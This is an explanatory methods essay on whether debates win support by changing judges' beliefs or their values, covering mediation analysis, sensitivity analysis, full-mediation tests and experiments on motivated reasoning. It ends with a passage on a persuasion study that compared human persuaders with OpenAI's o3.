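Even with perfect measures, the usual procedure needs an assumption called *sequential ignorability*. To state it, write M(t) for the belief a judge would hold with the debate (t = 1) or without it (t = 0), and Y(t, m) for the judge's support if the experimenter could set both the debate and the belief. For a judge who hears the debate, the indirect effect is

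Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

The second term is the support a judge would express after hearing the debate if they still held the belief they would have held without it. Researchers never observe this in an ordinary experiment. The crossover design described earlier is meant to create this situation, while mediation analysis uses data from other judges to estimate the support.

Write X for traits that the experimenter measured before the debate, and read ⊥ as "is statistically independent of" and | as "given". Sequential ignorability has two parts:

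{Y(t′, m), M(t)} ⊥ T | X = x

Y(t′, m) ⊥ M(t) | T = t, X = x

The first line means that, among judges with the same measured traits, those who hear the debate do not differ systematically from those who don't. Random assignment ensures this. The second line requires that, among judges with the same measured traits in the same group, those who are more confident that crime will fall do not differ from the rest in any other way that affects their support. The method also requires that every level of belief can occur in both groups.

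Random assignment does not make the second line true. Judges who trust the police will probably expect facial recognition to work better, and will also support it more for other reasons. The experimenter can measure trust beforehand and adjust for it, but can never be sure that every such trait has been measured. X also cannot include anything the debate changed, so the assumption fails if, for example, the debate changes a value that then affects both the belief and the verdict.

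### A belief that appears to explain everything

An example shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose a debate makes judges more confident that facial recognition works, raising this belief by 1 unit. It also raises their support by 0.5 units by making them care more about crime. The belief itself has no effect on support. Trust in the police, U, raises both, and e is a random influence on belief:

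Belief = T + U + e

Support = 0.5 × T + U + noise

U and e each have variance 1 and are independent of each other and of the noise. The experimenter knows who heard the debate and measures belief and support, but not trust.

1. The first two regressions are correct. They show that the debate raises support by 0.5 and belief by 1.
2. Within each group, belief varies because of U and e, so its variance is 2. Belief and support vary together only because of U, so their covariance is 1. The coefficient for belief is therefore 1/2 = 0.5, although its true effect is zero.
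3. The estimated indirect effect is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which leaves a direct effect of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

The experimenter would report that the debate won support entirely by informing the judges, when this belief contributed nothing.

Simonsohn (2022), in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, explains the error with two students who study for the same number of hours, although only one has weekly quizzes that encourage studying. The student without quizzes probably likes maths more, and so will probably do better in the exam. The same reasoning applies to two judges who both have a belief of 1. For the judge who heard the debate, the debate accounts for the whole unit, so U + e is 0 and the best guess for U is 0. For the judge who did not, U + e is 1. If the variables follow normal distributions, half of this comes from trust on average, so the best guess for U is 0.5. Among judges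 with equal beliefs, those who heard the debate therefore trust the police less. Their lower trust reduces their support by 0.5, which offsets the 0.5 that the debate added.

The false indirect effect appears whatever the debate's real effect on support is:

| True direct effect | True indirect effect | Estimated direct effect | Estimated indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
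| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the top row, the debate has no effect on anyone's support, but the analysis estimates that it raised support by changing judges' beliefs and lowered it in some other way. A larger sample would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

If the experimenter measured trust accurately and included it in the regression, the coefficient for belief would fall to zero and the debate's direct effect would be correct. Asking judges for their beliefs and support before the debate also helps, because lasting traits such as trust will already have affected those answers. But the earlier answers don't account for differences in how judges respond to the debate. A judge who takes a liking to the debater may accept more of the debater's figures and adopt more of the debater's priorities. The new beliefs would then seem to explain support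 that came from the new priorities.

### Sensitivity analysis

Researchers cannot use the data to test whether sequential ignorability holds, so Imai and colleagues recommend calculating how large a violation would change the conclusion. They use ρ (rho), the correlation between the errors in two regressions, one for the mediator and one for the outcome that includes the mediator. If the assumption holds, ρ is zero. A hidden trait that raises both belief and support makes ρ positive. The researcher calculates the indirect effect for every possible ρ and reports the value of ρ at which the effect disappears.

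In the immigration experiment, the estimated effect through anxiety would be zero if the correlation ρ were 0.43, and it would lose statistical significance above 0.34. General fearfulness could produce such a correlation, since fearful people may be both more anxious and more opposed to immigration. To reduce the estimated effect to zero, fearfulness would have to explain about 26 percent of the variation in both anxiety and opinion, or a larger share of one and a smaller share of the other.

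Imai and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective cut-off for judging whether 0.43 is reassuring, and suggest comparing studies. In a 1997 framing study by Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, the indirect effect would disappear at 0.48, so that result is slightly more robust by this measure. But such comparisons can mislead. If the noise in the facial recognition example also has a variance of 1, the false indirect effect disappears at a ρ of 0.5, so it would look more robust than either published result even though the belief had no effect.

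The figure is more useful when the experimenter has evidence about likely hidden traits. Suppose a pilot study finds that trust in the police explains 5 percent of the variation in both belief and support. If a trait would have to explain 26 percent to account for the effect, trust alone is too weak to do so, though traits nobody thought of still could.

This analysis covers only traits that existed before the treatment, not anything the debate itself changes. Imai and Yamamoto developed another version for mediators that affect one another in *Identification and Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Causal Mechanisms*. The analysis also assumes that the mediator came before the outcome. If judges decide to support facial recognition and then adjust their beliefs to fit, no value of ρ reveals that the assumed order is wrong.

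### Objections and implicit mediation

Some researchers think that better statistics cannot rescue the usual procedure. Bullock, Green and Ha argued in 2010 that even experiments that manipulate the mediator face serious problems:

- **Other mediators.** An intervention meant to change one mediator may change others too. A report that raises the judge's probability of less crime may also make the judge trust the police more.
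- **Unrepresentative people.** The intervention shows the mediator's effect only on people whose mediator it changes. Judges who respond to a report may differ from those who respond to a debate.
- **Different effects on different people.** As the earlier example about fines showed, multiplying two averages can give the wrong answer when people differ.

Bullock and Green prefer implicit mediation, which compares different versions of the treatment. Simonsohn adds that these versions should change the mediator by different amounts, and that researchers then use *instrumental variables*, which estimate a variable's effect from only the variation in it that random assignment causes.

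In a debate experiment, the debater could cite one, two or three successful trials of facial recognition, with the rest of the debate the same. Suppose the changes compared with judges who heard no debate are:

| Trials cited | Change in the probability of less crime | Change in support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9 points |
| 2 | 0.2 | 14 points |
| 3 | 0.3 | 19 points |

Each 0.1 increase in probability is associated with 5 more points of support, so an increase from 0 to 1 corresponds to 50 points. A version of the debate that did not change the belief would be expected to add 4 points, which is the estimated effect of everything else the debate does.

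In the earlier example, this would show that the belief has no effect, because versions of the debate that raised it by 1 and by 2 units would both raise support by 0.5. Trust in the police does not distort the result, because random assignment makes average trust about the same for every version. But the method requires that the additional trials affect support only through the belief. If hearing about more trials also made judges care more about crime, the 50 points would partly reflect that change in values.

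### Showing only that the debate changed a belief

Many researchers avoid mediation analysis and only estimate the treatment's effect on a possible mediator, which Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024) call an *intermediate outcome test*. In *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms*, they examined 487 empirical papers from three leading political science journals. Of the 161 papers that tested a mechanism with numerical data, only 16 used formal mediation analysis, while about 40 percent used an intermediate outcome test.

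For example, in a field experiment in Chile, Balcells, Palanza and Voytas randomly assigned students to tour a museum about the victims of the Pinochet dictatorship. The tour increased the students' emotions and their support for democratic institutions, and they concluded that emotion was an important part of how the tour worked. But the students who became emotional may not have been the ones whose support increased, and even if they were, their emotions may not have affected their support.

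Blackwell and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, an intermediate outcome test can neither establish a mechanism nor rule one out. Their proof divides people by how the treatment affects their mediator. For a debate and a yes-or-no belief, some judges gain the belief, some lose it and the rest stay the same. The average effect on belief is the share who gain it minus the share who lose it. The indirect effect on the verdict depends on how much the belief matters to each of these groups:

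Indirect effect = (share who gain the belief × its average effect on their verdicts) − (share who lose the belief × its average effect on their verdicts)

A debate can change votes through a belief even when the average belief stays the same. Suppose a debate convinces 30 of 100 judges that facial recognition cuts crime and convinces 30 others, who used to believe this, that it does not. If 20 of the newly convinced judges switch to supporting the system because of their new belief, and the 30 who lost the belief would have opposed the system anyway, the system gains 20 votes. A debate can also have a large effect on belief and no indirect effect on votes, for example if 40 judges gain the belief and nobody loses it, but those 40 care only about privacy.

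Blackwell and colleagues also consider the case where the mediator and outcome are yes-or-no variables. Even with an unlimited sample, complete data on treatments, mediators and outcomes are always consistent with a positive, negative or zero indirect effect. Assuming that the mediator has a positive average effect on the outcome does not settle the direction either.

It helps to assume that the treatment never moves anyone's mediator in the unexpected direction. The indirect effect then cannot be larger than the average effect on the mediator. Suppose a debate increases support for the system by 20 percentage points and increases the share of judges who believe it cuts crime by 5 points, from 40 to 45 percent. If nobody lost that belief because of the debate, at most 5 of the 20 points came through the belief, and at least 15 came from something else.

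This assumption may be reasonable for a one-sided message, but it is much less plausible for a debate, where the opponent tries to move the judge's beliefs the other way. The experimenter can disprove it by finding a group of judges whose belief falls on average, perhaps those who already distrusted the police, but failing to find one would not prove it. The 5-point limit also applies only to the yes-or-no version of the belief, which misses changes in a believer's confidence.

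### Testing whether the measured beliefs explain everything

Researchers can ask whether a mediator could account for all of an effect, instead of estimating how much of the effect passed through it. *Testing Mechanisms* (Kwon and Roth, 2026) develops a test of this hypothesis, called *full mediation*. In the notation above, full mediation means that Y(1, m) = Y(0, m) for every person and every value of the mediator, so once a judge's belief is fixed, hearing the debate makes no difference to the verdict. Testing for full mediation is close to asking whether a debater won only by informing the judges.

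The test does not require belief to be as good as random. In its simplest form, it needs a randomly assigned treatment and the assumption that the treatment never moves anyone's mediator in the unexpected direction. Suppose judges in a debate experiment fall into these groups, according to whether they believe that facial recognition cuts crime and whether they support it:

| | Don't believe, support | Don't believe, oppose | Believe, support | Believe, oppose |
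|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debate | 15% | 45% | 30% | 10% |
| Debate | 25% | 15% | 50% | 10% |

1. If the debate never causes anyone to lose the belief, the 40 percent who don't believe after the debate would not have believed without it either.
2. Under full mediation, the debate cannot change these judges' verdicts, because it does not change their belief.
3. The debate can therefore take people out of the "don't believe, support" group by convincing them that the system works, but it cannot add anyone to it.
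4. That group is 10 percentage points larger with the debate, so full mediation is false. At least 10 of the 40 percent, or a quarter of the judges who would not believe in either case, changed their verdicts for some other reason.

Kwon and Roth applied the test to an experiment in Saudi Arabia by Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott. Most men there underestimated how many other men accepted women working outside the home. Bursztyn and his colleagues told a random group of men the real figures, then let all the men choose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-search service. Men who had learned the figures chose the service more often, and three to five months later more of their wives had applied for jobs.

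The job-search service could not explain the whole effect. Among couples who had not used it, more wives applied for jobs if their husbands had received the information. This held even when these wives were counted as a share of all couples in their group, including those who had used the service. Kwon and Roth rejected full mediation at the 5 percent level. They estimated that among women whose husbands would not have signed up with or without the information, the information led at least 11 percent to apply.

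Kwon and Roth also reanalysed an experiment by Baranov and colleagues in which therapy for new mothers improved the women's economic position. Baranov and colleagues had suggested that the therapy worked by making a grandmother more likely to live in the home and by improving the women's relationships with their husbands. Kwon and Roth found that neither change alone could explain the whole effect. They could not reject the possibility that the two together did, but noted that this does not rule out other mechanisms.

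The test can handle several mediators, or mediators with more than two values. Researchers can also allow a chosen share of people to move in the unexpected direction. This allowance is useful for debates, but it weakens the evidence. In the facial recognition example, the figures would be compatible with full mediation if researchers allowed 10 percent of judges to lose the belief, because those judges could be the extra 10 percent who support the system without believing that it works.

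Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs (2026), in *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms*, offer a test that does not restrict the direction in which beliefs move. When the treatment is random, they test full mediation together with the assumption that no hidden trait affects both the mediator and the outcome. If both hold, then

Y ⊥ T | M, X

Among judges with the same beliefs and measured traits, support should not depend on whether they heard the debate. The test uses machine learning to adjust for many traits, and it also works with continuous mediators, such as probabilities. In simulations, it performed well with a few thousand observations, which is more than many debate experiments have. Huber and colleagues rejected the combined hypothesis in both the Saudi and therapy experiments.

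A rejection in Huber and colleagues' test is harder to interpret than one in Kwon and Roth's, because a hidden trait such as trust in the police could cause it even if the debate worked only through beliefs. But if Huber and colleagues' test does not reject, the result gives some support to an ordinary mediation estimate as well as to full mediation.

That support is limited, because the useless belief in the earlier example would pass this test if all the variables were normally distributed. Among judges with the same belief, the difference in trust exactly cancels the debate's effect on support. Huber and colleagues assume that such coincidences do not occur. An exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, but a near one would be hard to detect without a very large sample. Kwon and Roth's approach cannot detect the problem either, because a debate that did work through the belief could produce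 the same data. Only a different experiment, such as one that varies the number of trials the debater cites, could distinguish the two cases.

### What rejecting full mediation says about values

If a test shows that the measured beliefs cannot explain a debate's whole effect, and the test's assumptions hold, something else must have changed some verdicts. That could be a change in the judges' values, but it could also be a change in an unmeasured belief or a shift of attention.

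Recording beliefs too coarsely can also cause a rejection. Suppose the experimenter counts judges as believers if they put the probability of less crime above 50 percent. A judge who moves from 10 to 45 percent counts as a non-believer both before and after the debate, but may well change sides. Dividing the probabilities into ten bands would reduce this problem, but two beliefs would then have 100 possible combinations, and the experimenter would need many more judges to have enough in each.

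The experimenter can look for evidence about values by repeating the test with a measure of values as an additional mediator, such as the number of wrongful stops the judge would accept to prevent one assault. If beliefs alone cannot explain the verdicts but beliefs and this number together can, a change in values becomes a more plausible explanation. The experimenter should also check that the debate changed the number. Adding any mediator spreads the judges over more combinations of answers, and the test may stop rejecting only because each combination has too few judges.

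## When values alter beliefs and beliefs alter values

Adding a measure of values to a mediation analysis does not fully separate changed beliefs from changed values, because a change in one can cause a change in the other. A judge who comes to care more about violent crime may also become more confident that facial recognition reduces it. The experimenter would measure both changes correctly, but a single appeal to the judge's values could have caused both. The measures can also interfere with each other, since a question about values may affect the answer to a later question about facts.

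### Asking about values before facts

Barron, Becker and Huck (2025), in *Motivated political reasoning*, tested whether thinking about values changes what people believe. Their online experiment in January 2020 had 1,500 Americans in its four main groups. It used six pairs of statements, each with one claim about how the world ought to be and one about how it is:

| Subject | Value statement | Factual statement |
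|---|---|---|
| Migration | People should be free to move between countries | Free movement of labour benefits every country economically |
| Animal welfare | Eating animals is wrong | Animals feel less pain than humans |
| Gender equality | Policymakers should aim for gender equality | Discrimination is the main reason women earn less than men |
| Abortion | Abortion should be legal | Women feel more distress after an abortion than after a miscarriage |
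| Prostitution | Prostitution should be illegal | Liberal prostitution laws make human trafficking easier |
| Same-sex marriage | Gay couples should have the same rights as heterosexual couples | Societies that allow same-sex marriage are happier |

One group of 375 people rated only how likely the factual statements were to be true. Another group of 385 first rated how much they agreed with the value statements. Neither group received new information. The researchers scored the factual answers from 1 to 5, with higher scores for answers that supported the values typical of the political left.

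Overall, the two groups' factual beliefs did not differ significantly (p = 0.09). But a difference appeared when the researchers separated people to the left of the sample's average political position from those to the right of it:

| | Facts only | Values first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3.594 | 3.669 | +0.075 |
| Right | 3.325 | 3.201 | −0.124 |
| Gap | 0.269 | 0.468 | +0.199 |

Each side's answers moved towards the beliefs typical of that side, so the overall average changed little. The gap between them grew by about three-quarters but was still less than half a point on a five-point scale. Based on the published standard errors, the right's shift was statistically significant on its own, while the left's was just short of significance.

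Barron and colleagues predicted that the gap would widen, but did not specify this analysis in advance. The result holds with other measures of political position. The gap between people who voted for Clinton and those who voted for Trump in 2016 was 0.304 with facts only and grew by 0.315. The recruitment platform had recorded those votes separately, so the value questions cannot have influenced them.

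### What the value questions may have changed

The experiment shows that asking people about their values can change the factual beliefs they report, but not that changing their values changes their beliefs, because the researchers only prompted people to think about values they already held. An earlier version of the study, *Motivated Political Reasoning* (Barron, Becker and Huck, 2022), calls its estimate a lower bound on the influence of values, since a real change in values should have a stronger effect than a reminder. People in the facts-only group may also have already fitted their beliefs to their values.

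The estimate is a lower bound only if values caused the shift, and there are other possible explanations. All six subjects were politically contentious, so the value questions may have reminded people which side they were on. Barron and colleagues suggest that people were conforming to their political group. An experiment could test this by adding a third group that first answers questions about their party or about unrelated political disputes. If the gap in beliefs widened just as much in that group, the specific values would not be necessary to explain the widening.

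Some participants may also have given answers that expressed loyalty to their side or looked consistent with what they had just said. The researchers did not pay participants for accurate beliefs. They asked participants to divide $3 between themselves and a charity connected with each subject, and found that the value questions had no substantial effect on donations. This fits the idea that only the stated beliefs changed, but donations may not be very sensitive to beliefs.

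The factual statements probably made a shift more likely. Barron and colleagues chose claims without a clear scientific consensus, because people can more easily believe what suits them when they don't expect anyone to prove them wrong. A judge's belief about a published trial of facial recognition may be harder to move in this way than a belief about the technology's effects in ten years.

### Moral arguments that changed factual beliefs

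A stronger test is to change people's moral views and see whether their factual beliefs change too. Liu and Ditto (2013) did this with capital punishment in *What Dilemma?*, after studying how moral and factual beliefs are correlated.

In one study, more than 1,500 people answered moral and factual questions about capital punishment, stem cell research, forceful interrogation and condom education. The moral questions set consequences aside, such as whether the death penalty is wrong even if it prevents violent crime. The factual questions covered costs and benefits, such as how well the death penalty deters crime and how often courts convict innocent people. On all four issues, people who thought a policy inherently wrong also tended to expect more costs and fewer benefits from it. The link was somewhat stronger among conservatives but appeared across the political spectrum, according to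 the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* commentary on the study.

Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto (2018) acknowledge an innocent explanation for these correlations in *What is right is right*. People may judge a policy by its consequences and condemn it because they think it doesn't work. The instruction to ignore consequences should prevent this, but people may not be able to follow it.

The experiment was designed to rule this explanation out. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, describe the procedure:

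1. Participants gave their moral and factual beliefs about capital punishment.
2. They read an essay arguing either that it is inherently moral or that it is inherently immoral. Neither essay mentioned any costs or benefits.
3. They answered the questions again.

The essays changed people's moral views in the intended directions, and their factual beliefs changed too. People who read that capital punishment is immoral came to think it more likely to kill innocent people and less likely to prevent crime. Those who read the opposite essay came to expect more benefits and less harm from it.

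This is better evidence than the priming experiment, because the essays changed moral views and contained no facts that could explain the new beliefs. It still does not prove that the moral views caused the change in beliefs. The essays might have made people like or dislike capital punishment in general, and that attitude could have shaped both their moral and factual answers. Readers might also have inferred that someone who argues so well against the death penalty probably has practical objections too. Whichever explanation is right, the main lesson for a debate experiment is that a debater can change a judge's factual beliefs without presenting any evidence about them.

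Moral appeals might also affect how certain a judge feels. Cao (2026) found that moral conviction made people more confident in their factual judgements but no more accurate. An experimenter could therefore be mistaken in treating greater certainty as a sign that the judge had learned something.

### Verdicts that change how judges see the evidence

Beliefs and values can also change to fit a verdict that the judge is already leaning towards. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, studied this with an invented libel case. A software company, Quest, sued an investor, Jack Smith, who had posted a negative message about Quest online shortly before the company went bankrupt.

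The two sides disagreed on six points. Three were factual: whether the message was well founded, whether it caused the collapse, and whether Smith acted out of spite. The other three concerned law or policy, including whether society benefits from free speech on the internet and whether the internet is more like a newspaper or a telephone system.

Before hearing about the case, 54 students rated similar claims in unrelated settings from −5 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the arguments. To find out when any shift happened, the researchers told 30 of them to wait for a related ruling by another judge. While waiting, these students said which side they leaned towards and rated the arguments. They then learned that the ruling would not arrive, gave their verdicts and rated the arguments again.

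The main analysis left out six students who switched sides between their first leaning and their verdict. The other 48 split almost evenly, with 26 for Quest and 22 for Smith, yet three-quarters of them chose one of the top two confidence levels on a five-point scale. Their ratings of the arguments had shifted to support whichever side they were coming to favour. Most of the shift came before they committed to a verdict, so they were not just justifying a decision they had already made.

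In a further experiment, Holyoak and Simon changed the information on one point. Simon et al. (2004) report that more students then reached a verdict for the side the change helped, and that students' views also shifted on all the other points, including those with little or no connection to the changed one. For example, a student who received better evidence about Smith's motives might also change their mind about whether the internet resembles a newspaper.

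Holyoak and Simon explain these shifts with a network model. Each claim starts with some level of acceptance. Claims that support the same conclusion strengthen one another and weaken those that support the opposite conclusion, until the levels of acceptance stop changing. A conclusion that starts slightly ahead therefore strengthens the claims in its favour, which strengthen the conclusion further.

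Factual beliefs and feelings also influence each other. In *The Coherence Effect*, Simon, Stenstrom and Read (2015) separately varied the facts of a case, people's emotions towards someone involved in it, and the outcome they wanted. Changing any one of these also changed the other kinds of judgement.

This limits what an experimenter can learn by asking judges which arguments persuaded them. Judges may rate all the winning debater's arguments highly, including some that had no effect until the judge was already leaning that way. Holyoak and Simon also found that people's memories of their original positions shifted to match their final ones, so a judge who says "I always thought the system would work" may be wrong. Reusing judges is also risky, because the shifts from one case influenced verdicts in a later case on different legal issues.

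### How mediation analysis credits the wrong cause

Suppose a debater uses only value appeals, which add 1 unit to the value a judge places on less crime. That change then adds 0.6 units to the judge's belief that facial recognition cuts crime. If, for simplicity, support is half the value plus half the belief, it rises by 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

A mediation analysis with perfect measures of both would correctly show that the debate raised the belief by 0.6 and that each unit of belief adds 0.5 to support. The indirect effect through belief is therefore 0.3, or 37.5 percent of the total effect. The experimenter might report that the debater gained more than a third of this support by informing the judge, although the debater supplied no information.

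The figure of 0.3 correctly measures how much less support would have risen if something had stopped the judge's belief from changing (0.5 instead of 0.8). But the analysis covers only the last step before the verdict, and explaining how the debater won also requires knowing what changed the belief.

The error is larger if the experimenter measures only the belief. Suppose judges' values and the part of their beliefs that does not depend on their values each vary for reasons unrelated to the debate, with a variance of 1. Judges with higher beliefs then tend to have stronger values, so the coefficient for belief rises from 0.5 to about 0.72. The estimated indirect effect becomes 0.6 × 0.72 = 0.43, or 54 percent of the total. This is one way sequential ignorability can fail.

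### When evidence rightly changes a value

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and treat the effect of a changed belief as a change in fundamental values. Barron and colleagues point out that a rational person's values may depend on their beliefs, though not the other way round. Someone who learns that animals feel pain much as humans do may start to want a world in which nobody eats them. This person already thought suffering was bad, and the new fact led them to revise an instrumental value.

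Suppose a debater uses only evidence, which raises a judge's belief by 1 unit, and the judge then properly revises an instrumental value by 0.6 units. Support again rises by 0.8. Mediation analysis would now attribute 0.3 of this increase, or 37.5 percent, to changed values, even though the debater only informed the judge.

Measuring the size of each change does not reveal which one came first. All three of these debates end with the value up by 1, the belief up by 0.6 and support up by 0.8:

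| What the debater supplied | How the changes arose | Increase in support that began with information |
|---|---|---|
| Value appeals only | The value rose by 1, and the belief followed | 0 |
| Value appeals and evidence | Each changed separately | 0.3 |
| Evidence only | The belief rose by 0.6, and the value followed | 0.8 |

Mediation analysis gives 37.5 percent for belief in every row, but the share that began with information is zero, 37.5 or 100 percent.

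A judge may object more to stops after learning that police usually hold people for two hours after a false match. This change is instrumental because it results from a new belief about how long stops last. A trade-off question that specifies a 20-minute stop excludes some instrumental changes, including this one.

A belief that changes because a person's values changed can still be reasonable. A judge who starts to care about wrongful stops may think harder about evidence they had ignored earlier in the debate. The value appeal would then have led the judge to learn something, rather than to believe whatever suits their new values.

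### Varying who answers which questions, and when

Randomising the order of the questions shows whether one set of answers affects the other. Half the judges answer the factual questions first and half answer the value questions first. The experimenter can then base the main results on whichever set each judge answered first. But detecting an order effect takes a large sample. In Barron and colleagues' experiment, 760 people answered six factual questions each, and the widening of the gap was about three times its standard error. With a quarter as many people, the standard error would have doubled and the same widening would not have been statistically significant.

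Another option is to ask one random group of judges only about facts and another only about values. Neither set of answers can then influence the other, but the experimenter no longer knows which beliefs go with which values, and the formula for support multiplies the two. Suppose half the judges put the probability of less crime at 0.8 and half at 0.2, while half give that outcome a weight of 80 and half a weight of 20. If the beliefs and weights are unrelated, the prospect of less crime adds an average of 25 points to support. If the judges who care most also expect the system to work, the average is (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20) / 2 = 34 points.

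A debate that made judges' beliefs and values more consistent with each other could raise average support by 9 points without changing the average belief or the average value. Researchers could detect this by having a third randomly assigned group answer both sets of questions, though answering one set would somewhat influence answers to the other.

Both methods deal only with the effects of asking questions. If judges' values altered their beliefs during the debate, that will have happened in every group. To study this, the experimenter can pause the debate after each speech and measure both beliefs and values. If a judge's values change after a speech with no factual claims, and their beliefs change before anyone presents evidence, the change in values probably caused the change in beliefs.

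Timing can mislead because beliefs and values may both change within seconds, and the less sensitive measure will then seem to lag. A judge whose probability estimate rises from 55 to 65 percent may still tick "likely" on a five-point scale, so the change will not show until later. Asking for an interim opinion may also make the judge more committed to it. Holyoak and Simon could check for this because 24 of their students gave no interim ratings and could be compared with those who did. Randomly varying whether the evidence or the value appeals come first would be a stronger test than timing alone.

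### Comparing new beliefs with the evidence presented

The experimenter can also check whether the debate contained enough evidence to justify the change in belief. This check was simple in Liu and Ditto's experiment, because the essays contained no evidence about costs or benefits. Most debates contain some, so the experimenter has to estimate how much that evidence should have changed the judge's belief.

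Suppose the facial recognition judge starts with a 0.4 probability that the system will cut crime. Before the debate, the experimenter asks how likely a trial in another city would be to succeed if the system works, and if it does not. The judge answers 80 and 40 percent. The only evidence in the debate is one successful trial, so by Bayes' rule the judge's probability should become

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.57

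If the judge reports 0.75, the trial does not account for 0.18 of the rise. Before the debate, the experimenter should ask judges how strong they think the evidence is, because they may revise that assessment too. Simon, Snow and Read (2004), in *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, found that when people changed their preferred decision in a legal case, their evaluation of the facts changed to match. A judge asked after the debate might say that a successful trial would be far more likely if the system worked than if it didn't, which would make 0.75 look justified.

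The extra 0.18 may have causes other than changed values. People often fail to follow Bayes' rule, and a judge may reasonably infer more from a debater who seems honest and well informed. A second randomly assigned group that hears only the debater's facts can control for these explanations. If that group also reaches 0.75, the value appeals probably did not cause the excess. If it reaches only 0.57, the appeals probably did cause it, though perhaps by getting judges to take the trial more seriously rather than by changing their values.

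## Testing the methods where the cause is known

In an ordinary debate experiment, researchers don't know whether a judge's beliefs, values, or both changed, so they can't measure how often a method gets this wrong. They have to test the method where they already know what changed. They can pay judges to decide by assigned values, so that a debate should change only beliefs. They can get judges to agree on all the facts, so that only values should change. Or they can use simulated judges, which are programs whose probabilities and utilities they know exactly.

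Suppose an experimenter runs 100 debates that could change only beliefs and 100 that could change only values, each with its own group of judges. The method gives these answers:

| What changed | "Beliefs" | "Values" | "Cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only beliefs | 75 | 5 | 20 |
| Only values | 20 | 40 | 40 |

The method wrongly answers "values" in only 5 percent of the debates that changed beliefs, but the share of its "values" answers that are wrong can be much higher when most debates change beliefs. Suppose debaters outside the laboratory win by changing beliefs nine times out of ten. Among 1,000 debates, the method would answer "values" wrongly for 45 of the 900 that changed beliefs and correctly for 40 of the 100 that changed values. More than half of its "values" answers would be wrong, compared with 3 percent of its "beliefs" answers.

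A few tests are not enough to show that errors are rare. A method that makes no mistakes in 30 tests could still have an error rate of almost 10 percent.

### Paying judges to follow assigned values

In the facial recognition example, the experimenter could give each judge some money and take back $1 for every serious assault and 10 cents for every wrongful stop in an imaginary city. The debaters argue about how many of each there would be with the system. One assault costs the judge as much as 10 stops however moving a speech is, so if the method finds that the judge's weights have changed, it has made an error.

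Real payments may matter less than expected. In *Induced-Value Tests of Contingent Valuation Elicitation Mechanisms*, Vossler and McKee (2006) assigned people values for a good and tested four survey methods for measuring those values. People's votes did not differ systematically between real and hypothetical payments.

Misunderstanding is a more serious problem. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, Cason and Plott (2012) gave people a card that they could exchange for $2 and used a standard procedure to measure what it was worth to them. People name the lowest price they would accept, and if a randomly drawn price is higher, they sell at the drawn price. The best answer is therefore $2, but the measured values differed from $2 in ways that researchers often attribute to unusual preferences. Cason and Plott traced the difference to people who had misunderstood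 the rules, apparently thinking they would receive the price they named. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) broadly replicated the results in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*.

A question with a known answer can show who has misunderstood a task. *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014) used one to study why people ask more to sell something they own than they would pay to get it. The effect remained among people who had understood the task, so misunderstanding could not fully explain it. In a debate experiment, judges who can't work out that one assault counts as much as 10 stops will probably give unreliable answers about their own values.

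### Assigned and real values in the same game

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared persuasion under assigned and real values. The study's main aim was to find out whether an AI model plans its arguments around what the other person knows and wants. In each game, either a person or OpenAI's reasoning model o3 tried to persuade a target to choose one of three policy proposals.

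Each of the three proposals could raise, lower or leave unchanged three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knew all nine effects, but the target did not know four of them. The target would choose the persuader's proposal after learning two particular effects, but would choose a different one after learning all nine. In some games the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in the others the persuader had to ask or guess.

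The three experiments differed in who the targets were and where their values came from:

1. The target was a program with assigned values. It always chose the proposal that best fitted those values and the effects it knew about, so persuaders could win only by giving it information.
2. The targets were people with assigned values, who could earn $1 for choosing the best proposal by those values.
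3. The targets were people who followed their own values, which Moore and colleagues had estimated from a survey before the games.

Persuaders won this share of the games:

| Target | People, target's views hidden | People, target's views shown | o3, target's views hidden | o3, target's views shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29% | 22% | 6% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | 34% | 35% | 51% | 66% |
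| People with their own values | 37% | 54% | 43% | 94% |

The 94 percent figure comes from only 18 games, but when o3 could not see the target's views, it clearly did much better against people than against the program.

Moore and colleagues point out that persuaders in the third experiment could also win by changing what targets cared about. For example, a persuader whose proposal would speed up AI development could convince the target to care more about speed. To look for signs of this, the researchers worked out what the program would have chosen if it had started with each target's values and received the same information. When targets had assigned values, human persuaders won 34 percentage points more often than they would have against the program, and o3 won 49 points more often. When targets followed their own values, the gaps were 41 and 54 points. Moore and colleagues conclude that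 persuaders were probably changing how much weight targets gave to the different effects.

The experiment with assigned values tests this reasoning and suggests that the gap is a poor measure of value change. Most of the gap was already there when targets were supposed to have fixed values. It grew by only 7 points for human persuaders and 5 for o3, and the standard errors of these increases are about 7 and 10 points if every game is treated as independent. Moore and colleagues did not report asking targets about their values again after the games.

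Other differences between people and the program can explain much of the gap. When two proposals were equally good, the program kept its first choice, but people could switch. With assigned values, people made the same choice as the program in 61 percent of games and an equally good one in another 20 percent. In the remaining 19 percent, they chose a proposal that was better for them given all the facts.

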